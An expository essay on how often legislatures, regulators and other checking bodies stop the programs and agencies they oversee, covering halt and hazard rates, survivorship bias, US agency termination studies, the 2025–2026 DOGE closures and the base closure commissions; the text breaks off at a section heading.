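# How often institutions stop the technology programs they were built to check

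## What counts as a stop, and how stops are counted

Many institutions have the power to stop a technology program that someone else runs. A legislature can refuse to fund a weapon, a regulator can refuse to license a reactor, an ethics board can reject an experiment, and states can agree by treaty to give up testing a bomb. Scholars of government have long asked how often these institutions actually stop anything. The question has become pressing because lawmakers, AI companies and campaigners now propose powers to halt AI development, and there is a record of how similar powers have been used in other fields.

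The disagreement over that record is partly about facts and partly about how to count. One scholar counts an agency as ended when it changes its name, while another does so only when its work stops. Critics also calculate a regulator's refusal rate differently, with one dividing its refusals by all the projects it reviewed and another by only the few it had doubts about.

### Stop, pause, restructuring, transfer

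In 1994 Republicans in the US Congress campaigned on closing three science agencies in the Interior Department, and the next year, with a new majority, they tried to do it. Lewis (2002) describes the results in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of that agency's people and work moved to the US Geological Survey. The Survey was the third agency Republicans had campaigned on closing, and it kept operating as it had since 1879.

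In a stop, the activity itself ends, and the Bureau of Mines comes close to this. In a transfer of functions, the organization disappears but most of its work continues elsewhere, as happened with the National Biological Service. A restructuring keeps the program but changes it. Managers merge it with another program, split it, redesign it or place it under a new superior (some studies call this mutation). A pause is a stop that somebody intends to lift, on a set date or once some condition is met. Pauses are hard to count because a pause looks the same as a stop on its first day and becomes a stop if nobody ever lifts it.

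Which of these outcomes matters depends on why one is asking. A politician who wants a smaller government may be content to close an office. Someone who fears the activity gains very little from a transfer, because the danger remains if a laboratory shuts and its staff continue the same experiments at another. *What Happens after Program Termination?* (Krause, Yi and Feiock, 2014) summarizes a related distinction that the political scientist Peter deLeon drew in 1978. Governments can end functions, organizations, policies or programs. Functions, such as air defence, are the broadest and the hardest to end completely, while programs, such as one model of interceptor missile, are the narrowest and the easiest.

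An agency's work tends to continue after the agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucking, in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining duties. Lewis treats this as the usual pattern. *The Dynamics of Policy Change* similarly argues that most policies that end are replaced by others.

Researchers therefore have to choose which changes count as an ending, and they choose differently. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed. Under the second criterion, some of the staff and work may persist. Lewis leaves out agencies that only changed their names or moved whole into a larger agency. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*,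 reviewed a dozen studies and found definitions ranging from complete disbandment to a change of name. They attribute the differences to what scholars want to study. Those who study political control want to capture every intervention by a minister, so even a renaming can count. The paper's example is the Dutch air traffic agency, which in 1998 changed its name from one meaning "air traffic security" to one meaning "air traffic control". Scholars who study institutions would say that the agency adapted and survived.

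The strict definition, which excludes transfers, is the right one for judging powers to halt a technology, but it requires detailed data. Sikt's *Change Codes Documentation*, the manual for Norway's database of state bodies, has separate codes for bodies that end by absorption, splitting, merger and "pure termination". According to the manual, coders have probably overused the last code because they often had no information on whether the functions went elsewhere. So even a careful count of stops is likely to include some unnoticed transfers.

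### Money, permission and advice

Checking bodies also differ in what they can do to a program they dislike. Some control its funding. A parliament that votes on a budget or a foundation that renews a grant can end a program by declining to pay, without having to find it unsafe or unlawful. Where legislators must approve the money each year, the program loses its funding if nobody acts, although routine renewal can make this hard to notice. This power works only on programs that depend on the funder's money, so a company with its own revenue can ignore it.

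A licensing body deals with developers who have their own money but need permission. It has halt authority, the legal power to order that an activity stop or not begin. If officials do nothing, the project waits, unless the law treats silence past a deadline as consent. Halt authority is easiest to use before anything is built, because revoking a running plant's licence takes away something that workers, customers and investors have come to rely on.

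An advisory body can only give its opinion. The program continues unless someone who controls its funding or has legal power over it takes the advice, which makes the adviser's successes hard to identify. A minister who cancels a project after a critical report may have done so because of the report, or may have already wanted to cancel and found the report convenient.

Many institutions combine these roles. For example, a research funder that requires ethical approval for its grants can withhold both money and permission. The differences still matter for counting, because a licensing board's refusals and an advisory committee's objections are different kinds of events, and a low number means something different for each.

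### The halt rate

The simplest measure of a mechanism is its halt rate:

halt rate = number of stops ÷ number of cases in which the mechanism could have produced one

Both the numerator and the denominator of a halt rate are hard to define. The numerator, for example, depends on whether withdrawn applications count as stops. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 applications over ten years and refuses 5, while another 100 applicants withdraw after officials let them know that a refusal is likely. The halt rate is 0.5% if only refusals count and 10.5% if the withdrawals count too. A critic who calls the regulator a rubber stamp and a defender who calls it strict could therefore be using the same records.

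Leaving out withdrawals probably misses most of what such a regulator does, because applicants who expect a refusal have good reason to withdraw quietly. But counting every withdrawal as a stop may give too high a figure, because some applicants come back. If 60 of the 100 return with a redesigned project and get approval, those 60 cases were restructurings, and the rate drops to 45 out of 1,000, or 4.5%. Others may have run out of money and would have withdrawn under any regulator.

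The halt rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 applications were routine renewals that no official would have considered refusing. The mechanism could hardly have stopped them, so the definition above excludes them from the count. The 105 refusals and withdrawals among the 200 contested applications then give a halt rate of 52.5%. Suppose instead that another 200 developers never applied because they expected a refusal. Adding them to the original figures gives 305 stops among 1,200 projects, or about 25%.

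Projects of that last sort leave no file, but they do exist. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), on the history of technological restraint, cites mechanized sawmills in England, which went undeveloped for centuries because people widely and wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A count of stops based on Parliament's decisions would not include this case.

The same choice comes up with a tripwire, a threshold set in advance that triggers a review or a stop when crossed. Suppose 200 programs have a cost limit, 20 exceed it, and 1 of those then ends. That is 0.5% of all programs and 5% of those that crossed the limit. The 0.5% measures how much the limit reduces the whole portfolio. Someone designing a tripwire will mostly want the 5%, which measures how likely a program is to end once it has crossed. Someone asking whether the limit has restrained spending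 might want neither figure, since the limit could have worked by keeping the other 180 programs under it.

### The hazard rate

A halt rate suits decisions that happen once. Agencies and long-running programs could end in any year, so scholars use the hazard rate for them, which is the chance that a program or agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. A program that ended in 2010 cannot end again, so it is left out of the calculation for later years.

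The step from one year to many is a multiplication, as Rodríguez, in *Discrete Time Models*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, explains. To survive three years a program must get through year one, then year two given that it got through year one, then year three given that it got through both. If the hazards in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ, then

chance of surviving n years = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

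and if the hazard is the same number h every year, this becomes (1 − h)^n.

With 1,000 imaginary programs and a hazard of 10%, 900 are left after one year, 810 after two and 729 after three. After ten years about 349 remain, where someone who simply added up ten lots of 10% would have expected none. Small hazards also do a surprising amount of work if they have long enough:

| Yearly hazard | Surviving after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
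|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 8% |

If agencies each have a 2% chance of closing each year, very few will close in any given year, but most will close within fifty years.

The percentage of agencies that ended is hard to interpret without the length of the period. Kuipers and colleagues insist on converting such percentages to yearly figures, and do so by dividing by the number of years. This is good enough for a rough ranking, but it understates the yearly hazard because it ignores that fewer agencies remain each year. If 60% of a group of agencies that started together end over 50 years, division gives 1.2% a year, while solving (1 − h)^50 = 0.4 for the yearly hazard h gives about 1.8%. If the same 60% end over 20 years, the figures are 3% and about 4.5%.

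Agencies start in different years, so Lewis uses the agency-year as the unit of observation. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions from 1972 to 1995, supplies 23 observations, one for each year. Dividing the number of endings by the number of agency-years gives an average hazard. An agency still operating when the data end counts for the years it has existed up to then.

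A constant h is convenient, but it implies that every program eventually ends, since (1 − h)^n shrinks toward zero. Lewis acknowledges that hazard models generally share this feature and that some agencies may never close. The average hazard also changes over time if programs have different hazards. Suppose half of a group of new programs are fragile, with a yearly hazard of 20%, and half are sturdy, with a hazard of 1%. The average hazard in the first year is 10.5%. Ten years later, nearly nine in ten survivors are sturdy and the average has fallen to about 3%, although each program's own hazard is unchanged.

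### The cases that go missing

The old programs still running today are the ones that survived. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said this is why many people believe government programs live forever. They think of Social Security and the interstate highways, and do not see the programs that did not survive.

Statisticians call the error survivorship bias, and their standard example comes from the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald had to recommend where to add armour to bombers, using records of where returning ones had been damaged. He chose the places with no damage. The textbook chapter *Selection bias* explains that the records covered only aircraft that came home, so the undamaged places showed where the lost ones had been hit.

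Survivorship bias can affect a sample of agencies that looks reasonable. In an early study, Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Lewis objects that this leaves out agencies created after 1923 and closed before 1973, which tilts the sample toward durable agencies. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, show that even data sets covering all existing countries can mislead if the factor under study helped determine which countries survived.

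Lists of famous cancellations have the opposite gap, because they leave out the programs that continued. Without the total number of programs, a halt rate can't be calculated from such a list, however long it is. The list is also a poor guide to why programs are stopped. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrates this problem using research on economic growth. Scholars had looked at a few fast-growing countries, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that all of them kept labour unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helped growth. When Geddes added the slow-growing countries, the relationship disappeared, because many of them repressed labour just as much.

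An explanation of why technology programs are stopped has to identify something that comparable continuing programs lacked. Suppose 9 out of 10 famous cancelled programs had run far over budget. If 81 of the 90 comparable programs that continued had also run far over budget, the share is 90% in both groups, and overruns don't explain which programs were stopped.

Both kinds of list also leave out technologies that were never built. Maas argues that people remember failures of arms control but largely forget the weapons nobody built, and so underestimate how often restraint has happened. That seems right, but unbuilt technologies are also the hardest cases to classify. Some were workable and somebody chose not to build them, while sponsors gave up on others because they would never have worked. Maas concedes that the motives are often difficult to untangle, and if nobody can establish why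 a project was abandoned, it can't safely be counted as a stop.

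## How often government programs and agencies end

Political scientists long assumed that American government agencies hardly ever close. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), and his findings mostly supported it. Researchers who later counted other agencies over other periods found agencies ending at yearly rates up to twelve times as high as his. Most of the difference comes from which agencies they included and what they counted as an ending.

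### Five counts

Kaufman found that 27 of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 were gone by 1973. Later authors disagree about the total number of agencies to compare this with. Lewis gives a total of 421, which would mean that 6% had ended. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, report that 15% of the 1923 agencies had disappeared, which implies a total of about 180. The smaller total is the right one, because the 421 appears to include every agency that existed at either date. An agency founded in 1950 would be in that total only if it still existed in 1973, so it could not have been among the 27. A loss of 15% over fifty years is a yearly hazard of about 0.3%.

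That figure is probably too low for the government as a whole. Kaufman missed the agencies that were created and abolished between his two dates, and he looked only at executive departments, where agencies may be less likely to end than independent commissions are. Boin and colleagues add that many of his agencies carried out core state functions, which governments seldom give up. Kaufman himself warned that his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity".

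Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, an official handbook with an appendix of abolished agencies, to identify 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. His article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a short notice of the article in The Wilson Quarterly. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, so an agency had, on average, about a 3.8% chance of ending in a given year. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the same data without the agencies that were meant to be temporary and found a similar share, with 227 of the remaining 398 (57%) ending.

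Boin and colleagues studied the 63 federal bodies set up in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. These bodies looked likely to end early because Roosevelt and Congress created them in a hurry, during an economic crisis, and with little experience of designing such organizations. Sixteen of them still existed in 2007.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, counted programs instead of agencies. An agency may run dozens of programs and can lose several without closing. Among 2,059 domestic programs the federal government set up between 1971 and 2003, they found 197 terminations and 1,056 restructurings.

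| Study | What it followed | Endings | Share ended | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | About 180 agencies alive in 1923, checked in 1973 | 27 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 agencies created 1946–1997 | 251 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of the same agencies, without temporary ones | 227 | 57% | 3.6% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies, followed to 2007 | 47 | 75% | 2.5% |
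| Berry, Burden and Howell | 2,059 domestic programs created 1971–2003 | 197 | 10% | about 1% |

### What the counts include

Lewis's high figure depends heavily on his definition, which counts an agency as dead even if much of its work continues. The government merged four law enforcement agencies into the new Drug Enforcement Agency, which added four deaths to the data even though drug enforcement continued. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board and divided its regulatory duties among three other bodies. The Council on Economic Policy, founded in 1973, lasted a year before another White House body absorbed it. Boin and colleagues' 75% has the same problem because they count every merger and split as a termination.

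59% is therefore an upper limit on how often these agencies' activities ended, and the true figure is probably well below it because transfers are so common. Lewis did not record in how many of the 251 cases the agency's functions ended too.

Berry, Burden and Howell's count is the most useful of the five here because it separates deaths from restructurings. They found 197 deaths and more than five times as many restructurings. Counting every restructuring as an ending would have raised the number of endings to 1,253.

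Neither data set is very informative about large technology programs. Lewis left out research institutions such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, and offices too small for the *Manual* to list. The program data exclude military procurement. So none of the rates in the table measures how often the Pentagon cancels a missile or an aircraft, and there is no good reason to assume that rate is close to the rate at which Congress ends domestic grant programs.

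### How the risk changes with age

If 1% of the remaining programs ended each year, 18% would be gone after twenty years (1 − 0.99^20). Berry, Burden and Howell report 15%. The figures differ because programs become less likely to end as they get older. An average over all program-years gives a lot of weight to young programs, since every program has a first year but only those that started early enough have a twentieth.

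Suppose a program's annual hazard is 1.2% in each of its first ten years and 0.4% in each of the next ten. If three quarters of the program-years in the data come from the first decade, the average hazard is 1%. But a new program faces ten years at each rate, so its chance of ending by year twenty is just under 15%.

Older scholars expected an agency's risk of being ended to fall with age. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that bureaus are in most danger immediately after their creation and become safer as they build ties to the groups they serve. Others argue that the danger grows with age, because the politicians who design a new agency protect it as well as they can, but the coalition behind it later breaks up.

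Carpenter and Lewis expected something in between, with the hazard of closure rising and then falling as an agency ages. In their model, a politician has created an agency without knowing how well it will work. Information arrives only occasionally, usually as a scandal or a failure, and each time the politician revises an estimate of how often there will be trouble. Because closing the agency is expensive and practically irreversible, the politician waits until the expected trouble outweighs both the cost of closing and the value of waiting to learn more. The hazard starts at zero because a new agency has had no time to build up a bad record. It rises as failures reveal the bad agencies, then falls because those still open are mostly ones that seldom fail. Some agencies never reach the threshold for closure.

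The data fit this reasonably well. Carpenter and Lewis estimated a hazard curve in which the risk only falls if the shape parameter is above 1, and rises before falling if it is below 1. Their estimate was 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05. Because that curve can take only those two shapes, they also estimated the risk separately for each of the first twenty years. It was highest in years two and five, and clearly lower in several later years.

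The early rise is the weaker part of the result. In the year-by-year estimates, the difference between year one and year five only just reaches significance at the 10% level. The timing of the peak is also uncertain, since Carpenter and Lewis put it at five years in one place and twelve in another. It seems safe to say that the risk of termination is concentrated early in an agency's life. Among the New Deal bodies, for example, 54% lasted no more than twelve years, 20 of the 63 lasted at least fifty, and few ended in between.

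### Who closes agencies

Agencies are most likely to end after their opponents win elections. Lewis compared the party in power when an agency was created with the party in power in each later year. The yearly hazard of termination was about 67% higher under a president from the other party. It more than tripled when one party had created the agency while holding the presidency and Congress and the other party then held both. Berry, Burden and Howell also found that changes in the party make-up of Congress strongly affected which programs lasted.

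One of Lewis's examples is the Bureau of Agricultural Economics. It had annoyed members of Congress with its predictions of cotton prices, and Southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community that touched on race. After Eisenhower took office, his agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished it and gave its functions to two other agencies.

Party also affects what politicians conclude from a failure. In the early 1950s, congressional investigators found that outsiders had influenced loans made by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties accepted that something was wrong, but Democrats wanted to put the corporation under a single administrator with stricter rules, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

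The endings of New Deal bodies are hard to explain by elections alone. Boin and colleagues found that 83% of the bodies that ended did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, the same party that had created them. More than half were gone before Republicans next held the presidency or Congress. Ronald Reagan, who promised to cut back the bureaucracy, abolished none of them. Many of these bodies dealt with the Depression, and a government can close an emergency body once the emergency is over, even if the same party stays in power.

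War has an even larger effect than a hostile president. Lewis found that agencies' hazard of termination was about two and a half times as high during the Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars as in peacetime. He attributes this to the freedom Congress gives presidents to rearrange the government for a war effort. If he is right, many wartime terminations were restructurings, and the finding is weak evidence of a government's willingness to give up any of its activities.

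Lewis found that agencies based on statute were about half as likely to end as those the executive created on its own. This is largely because a president can undo an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. Kaufman had found no such difference. Among the New Deal bodies, though, those Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 for the others, and the eight that began with an executive or departmental order averaged under nine. Some of this difference may reflect the kinds of jobs presidents give each type of agency, since an order is a quick way to set up something that nobody expects to last.

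A bad evaluation may not end a program unless a politician already wants to end it. Kasdin and McCann (2022), in *What drives program terminations for the federal government?*, surveyed current and former budget officials and congressional staff, then compared budget data with scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used to grade programs. The president's budget request and changes of party control in Congress affected which programs ended, but the grades did not seem to. Carpenter and Lewis's model predicts that closures follow soon after visible failures, but they did not test this prediction.

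Agencies also defend themselves, by cultivating the groups they serve and by taking on new work when the old work runs out.

### Deficits and divided government

Carpenter and Lewis found fewer closures when the budget was in deficit, even though politicians nearly always defend a closure as a way to save money. Their estimates imply that a $100 billion improvement in the budget balance, in 1995 dollars, raises the yearly risk of closure by about half.

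They attribute this to the cost of closing an agency. The government has to pay severance and accumulated leave, help staff relocate, and often buy off the agency's supporters with other spending. If the law still requires the agency's work, the government has to pay someone else to do it. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in 1996, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of the department's programs would continue anyway. She cited a Congressional Budget Office study which estimated that an earlier proposal, from the Reagan years, would save $3.5 million by eliminating the secretary's office and staff.

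Deficits may only appear to protect agencies, because a government with money to spend may set up large new agencies and fold old ones into them, which ends the old ones only on paper. Carpenter and Lewis checked this by adding the number of new agencies created each year to their three models. The effect of the budget shrank in all three. In one it was no longer significant, and in the other two it was borderline, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.11. These data therefore provide fairly weak evidence that deficits protect agencies, and even weaker evidence that they endanger them. Closures were more common when unemployment was high, as it often is during deficits, and Carpenter and Lewis had not expected this.

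Two studies by Lewis, the second with Carpenter, found that agencies are more likely to be closed under unified government than under divided government, when one party holds the presidency and the other controls Congress. Lewis first found the hazard about twice as high under unified government, and he and Carpenter later put the difference at a little over 60%. Both results make sense if closing an agency requires the branches to agree, because its supporters can then save it by controlling just one of them. But when Carpenter and Lewis replaced party labels with measures of politicians' preferences, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

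Berry, Burden and Howell's results for programs conflict with those for agencies on both deficits and divided government. The most likely reason is that abolishing an agency usually requires politicians to agree on a reorganization and pay for it. A small grant program can end because the people writing the budget leave it out, which saves money the same year. A shortage of money could therefore protect agencies while endangering programs. Nobody has established that this is what happened, and the two data sets also cover different periods. For now, neither a deficit nor a divided government is a reliable sign of whether closures are coming.

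### The closures of 2025 and 2026

All of these counts stop before 2025, when President Trump began the most aggressive attempt in decades to close parts of the federal government. In January he turned the US Digital Service, a technology office, into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). He then told agencies to work with DOGE teams to find contracts and grants to end.

The best-known closure was that of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran much of American foreign aid. In March 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programs. The State Department took over the rest on July 1. If the cancellations held, most of the programs stopped and the others were transferred, but Lewis's method would count all of this as a single death.

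USAID also shows the limits of protection by statute. The agency had a basis in law, but the administration cancelled its grants and dismissed most of its staff without waiting for Congress to repeal that law, so little remained for the law to protect. Carpenter and Lewis did not count agencies that still existed in law but had lost the money to operate, partly because such cases were rare. A study that covers 2025 could not reasonably leave them out.

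Smaller closures are hard to count because it is hard to find out which of them happened. DOGE published a running list, the "Wall of Receipts", of contracts, grants and leases that it said the government had ended. In July 2026 the list still showed savings of $110 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, checked the list. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) identifies a contract, listed with $1.7 billion in savings, for computer services at more than 700 military treatment facilities. DOGE had picked it for termination, but the Defense Department did not end it or reduce its scope, value or funding. According to The Preamble, a newsletter, DOGE agreed to let the contract continue after defence officials explained why they needed it, but the savings stayed on the list.

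Other entries described real terminations that DOGE had not caused. Of the 264 leases on the list, 108 were already being terminated when DOGE was created. GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96% of the savings it claimed from grants. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions, and USAID did not answer questions about a sample of its contracts and grants. The State Department told GAO it could not access information on terminated awards in USAID's old computer systems.

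Even when agencies did end contracts, they saved less than they announced, for much the same reason that Carpenter and Lewis gave for ending agencies. GAO's *DHS Contracts* (2026) concludes that contract terminations at the Department of Homeland Security will save less than reported. A contractor generally has up to a year after a termination to submit a settlement proposal, and the government often ends up paying.

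DOGE is hard to classify. Trump's order renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, with no end date, and set up a temporary organization inside it that ended on July 4, 2026. A post on an official DOGE account that day indicated that the formal mission was over. Carpenter and Lewis would have excluded the temporary organization from their data because its creators had always meant it to end.

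## How organizations resist closure, and how checking bodies fare

Kaufman thought so few agencies ended because nearly everyone involved with one has a reason to keep it going. The staff want their jobs, and the leaders usually believe in the work. Legislators on the committee that supervises the agency would lose most of the influence they have built up if it closed. Budget officials start from last year's figure and argue mostly about how much to change it. The people the agency serves, and the professional associations in its field, quickly notice threats to it. A politician who wants to close the agency has to overcome all of them, and usually has other priorities.

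Eugene Bardach's *Policy Termination as a Political Process* (1976) describes the end of a policy as a fight between coalitions. The side that wants to end it may include opponents who think the policy is wrong, economizers who want the money, and reformers who want to replace it with something better. These groups often disagree about what should come next, while the defenders only have to agree that the policy should continue. Bardach thought a policy was easier to end after a change of administration, in turbulent times, or when the ideas behind it had lost their authority. He also thought it helped to ease the losses of people who would be hurt by the ending, and to design policies from the start so that they could end.

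In *A theory of termination in the policy process* (1977), Peter deLeon gave six reasons why government organizations last so long. People dislike thinking about endings, and they build institutions to be permanent. Organizations adapt when attacked, coalitions form to defend them, and legal obstacles make them hard to close. Starting a replacement is also expensive. DeLeon proposed giving agencies internal incentives to evaluate their own programs and end the bad ones.

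In *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination* (1982), deLeon named cost, inefficiency and ideology as the grounds for ending a program, and judged that ideology mattered most. Kasdin and McCann later found that program grades had little apparent effect on terminations, which fits this judgment well. After Republicans in Congress tried to eliminate many programs in the mid-1990s, deLeon concluded in *Afterward* (1997) that termination was still not easy, especially when groups with little else in common united against it.

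### Beneficiaries, statutes and committees

Suppose closing a laboratory would save $50 million a year. Shared among 150 million taxpayers, that is about 33 cents each, and hardly anyone will write to a member of Congress over so little. The laboratory's 400 employees will write, as will its suppliers and the town's mayor. Most of the letters would therefore favour keeping the laboratory open, even if it were a complete waste of money.

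The American subsidy for mohair, the hair of the Angora goat, shows how a program can outlast the reason for it when its beneficiaries care enough. Congress began supporting wool and mohair producers in 1954, partly to secure material for military uniforms. The military reason disappeared within a few years, but the payments continued for decades. They went to a small number of ranchers, most of them in Texas, who cared about them far more than anyone else did. Congress voted in 1993 to phase the subsidy out, but it restored support for mohair in the 2002 farm law, after interest in saving the money had faded and while the ranchers still wanted the payments.

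Protection by statute roughly halved the risk of termination in Lewis's data, but its effect depends on the political system. According to the hardwiring thesis, politicians can make an agency last by writing its independence into law. Dommett and Skelcher (2014), in *Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform*, point out that the thesis assumes an American separation of powers. A British government normally has a majority in parliament, so it can repeal laws the last government passed.

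A statute can also protect an organization by slowing its closure. In 1977 Congress required the Pentagon to notify it and study the environmental effects before closing a military base above a certain size. The law still allowed closures, but it gave a base's defenders time to organize and several procedural steps to contest. The Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade afterwards.

Allies on legislative committees can add protection later, usually inside a bill that has to pass. In December 2025, members of Congress put a provision into the compromise version of the annual defence bill to stop the Pentagon privatizing the grocery stores it runs for military families (Jowers, 2025, *Lawmakers move to block effort to privatize military commissaries*). Six months later, House members used the draft of the next bill to try to prevent closures and service cuts at military hospitals and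 clinics (Kime, 2026, *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities*). A president could block either provision only by vetoing the whole defence bill that contained it.

### New missions and new names

An organization that has finished its job can look for another. The standard example is the March of Dimes, an American charity that Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. It paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which a large field trial showed to be effective in 1955. The foundation then had a national network of volunteers and a famous name, but polio was about to disappear from the United States. It turned to birth defects in 1958 and still exists, now working on the health of mothers and babies.

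The March of Dimes is famous because it survived, so its case is weak evidence that changing mission helps organizations survive. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) studied 142 independent US federal agencies between 1933 and 2011, 74 of which had ended by 2011. They counted changes in the mission statements that agencies supplied to the *United States Government Manual*. Forty-two agencies never changed theirs, while 13 did so at least 20 times. Agencies that changed their missions in the year or two before Congress intervened were more likely to end. Keeping the same mission did not clearly help either. Agencies that adjusted after Congress had changed the law did best.

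An agency may change its mission because it is already in danger of being closed, in which case the danger caused the change. But there is also a good reason for changing missions to work less well for public agencies than for charities. The March of Dimes needed only its donors to follow it to a new cause, whereas a federal agency gets its tasks from Congress and may annoy the people who fund it if it takes on others without being asked.

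Work can also survive when it is transferred to another organization, under a name that somebody else chooses. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, gives border guards as an example in *Abolishing public bodies* (2023). Over about twenty years, they worked for the Immigration and Nationality Directorate, the Border and Immigration Agency, the UK Border Agency and the UK Border Force, and did largely the same job in all four. The public expects somebody to check passports, so no minister could have ended the checks along with the organization.

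Governments that promise to shrink the state have an interest in counting such changes as closures. The British coalition government that took office in 2010 promised a "bonfire of the quangos", public bodies that work at some distance from ministers. Dommett (2015), in *Finally recognising the value of quangos?*, found that the coalition had cut the number of bodies but abolished relatively few functions, and called the result "bureau-shuffling".

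An agency that successfully resists closure may still have its work transferred to another body later. The US government set up the Federal Energy Administration in 1974, during the oil crisis, as a temporary agency. When the agency came up for renewal in Congress in 1976, Washington Monthly described how it had entrenched itself beforehand and answered its critics so well that it had become "untouchable". The next year Congress abolished it and gave its work to the new Department of Energy.

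### What agencies do when threatened

Researchers were able to watch agencies defend themselves during the British "bonfire of the quangos", when the government reviewed 264 types of public body in five months and proposed to reform 165 of them. Dommett and Skelcher followed twelve bodies from 2010 to 2013 and conducted 70 interviews, including 23 with the chairs and chief executives of public bodies.

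Most of these leaders thought it wrong to campaign against the government. One said that a public body should not "spend public money, fighting public money". Several instead cooperated publicly while pressing ministers in private for a different plan. Others argued about technical details, which worked because officials often knew little about the bodies they were closing. Six weeks after announcing one reform, a ministry asked the body concerned to write a report on what the reform would involve.

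Support from outside seems to have mattered more than any of these tactics. Ten of the twelve bodies faced abolition. Dommett and Skelcher classed four of the ten as having strong ties to the groups they dealt with, and three of those were safe by March 2013: the Youth Justice Board, the Security Industry Authority and the office of Chief Coroner. Only two of the other six were safe by then. Both were regulators, and the government had dropped its plans to transfer them to a larger body.

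The Youth Justice Board could call on police chiefs, magistrates and children's charities for support. The Security Industry Authority, which licenses private security guards, had the support of the industry it regulated. Security companies had originally lobbied for regulation, and the ministry had not fully understood this when it proposed closing the authority.

The exception was the UK Film Council. Film-makers and the public protested loudly, but the minister had announced its abolition as non-negotiable, and it went ahead. Timing also mattered. The Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, which monitored the fairness of tribunals, failed to avoid closure partly because the government had already given way on two other bodies and did not want to look weak. Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of outside support and ministerial determination. The classification is also uncertain,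 because the article's text describes the tribunals council as highly embedded, while its table of cases lists it as lacking stakeholder support.

Threatened organizations can also respond by spending money. Askim, Blom-Hansen and colleagues (2020) found that Norwegian municipalities facing a merger with their neighbours rushed to spend at the last minute, probably because a municipality that builds a swimming pool just before a merger keeps the pool but shares the bill. DeLeon had hoped to give organizations good reasons to shut down their own failures, but advance notice of the mergers gave these municipalities a reason to use up their money first.

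### The base closure commissions

The best-known method for overcoming resistance to closure comes from American military bases. By the late 1980s the Pentagon had more bases than it wanted, but it could not close the extra ones because members of Congress protected their local bases and helped colleagues protect theirs. In 1988 Congress gave a commission the job of choosing which bases to close, and in 1990 it passed a second law that set the procedure for later rounds.

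Under the 1990 law, the defense secretary draws up a list of bases to close or shrink, using published criteria. An independent commission holds public hearings and can remove bases from the list or add others. The president accepts or rejects the whole list. If the president accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against the entire list within 45 days, and the president can veto that resolution.

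The commission makes it harder for members of Congress to trade favours over individual bases. Because members vote on the whole list at once, a member whose base is on it needs help from a majority whose bases are not. Listed bases also close unless Congress blocks the list, whereas a base that takes an ordinary act of Congress to close stays open if nobody acts. Members can still fight for the local base and lose, which does them little harm with voters. In 2005 the House rejected a resolution to block that year's list by 324 votes to 85.

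The commissions closed 16 major bases in the 1988 round, 26 in 1991, 28 in 1993 and 27 in 1995. These 97 were about a fifth of the country's major bases. The 2005 round closed about two dozen more. No other method of closing US government facilities has a comparable record.

Many of these closures were transfers, though. When the Army closed its Walter Reed hospital in Washington in 2011, most of the work moved to an enlarged military hospital in nearby Bethesda. The commissions decided where the armed forces would do their work. Congress never asked them whether the work should be done, and a legislature might find it much harder to give up control over that question.

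The design also has a weak point. Although closures go ahead if Congress does nothing once a round has started, each round needs a new law to start it. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the commission's list but promised to keep many of the jobs at two large Air Force depots, in California and Texas, by handing the work to private companies on the same sites. Republicans accused him of using the process to win votes, and Congress did not authorize another round until 2001, for 2005. That round cost about $35 billion, compared with the $21 billion the commission had expected. The Pentagon then asked for a new round in six budget requests in a row, from 2012 to 2017, and Congress refused every time. In 2017 the Pentagon estimated that 19% of its capacity was surplus.

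### Whether checking bodies are easier to close

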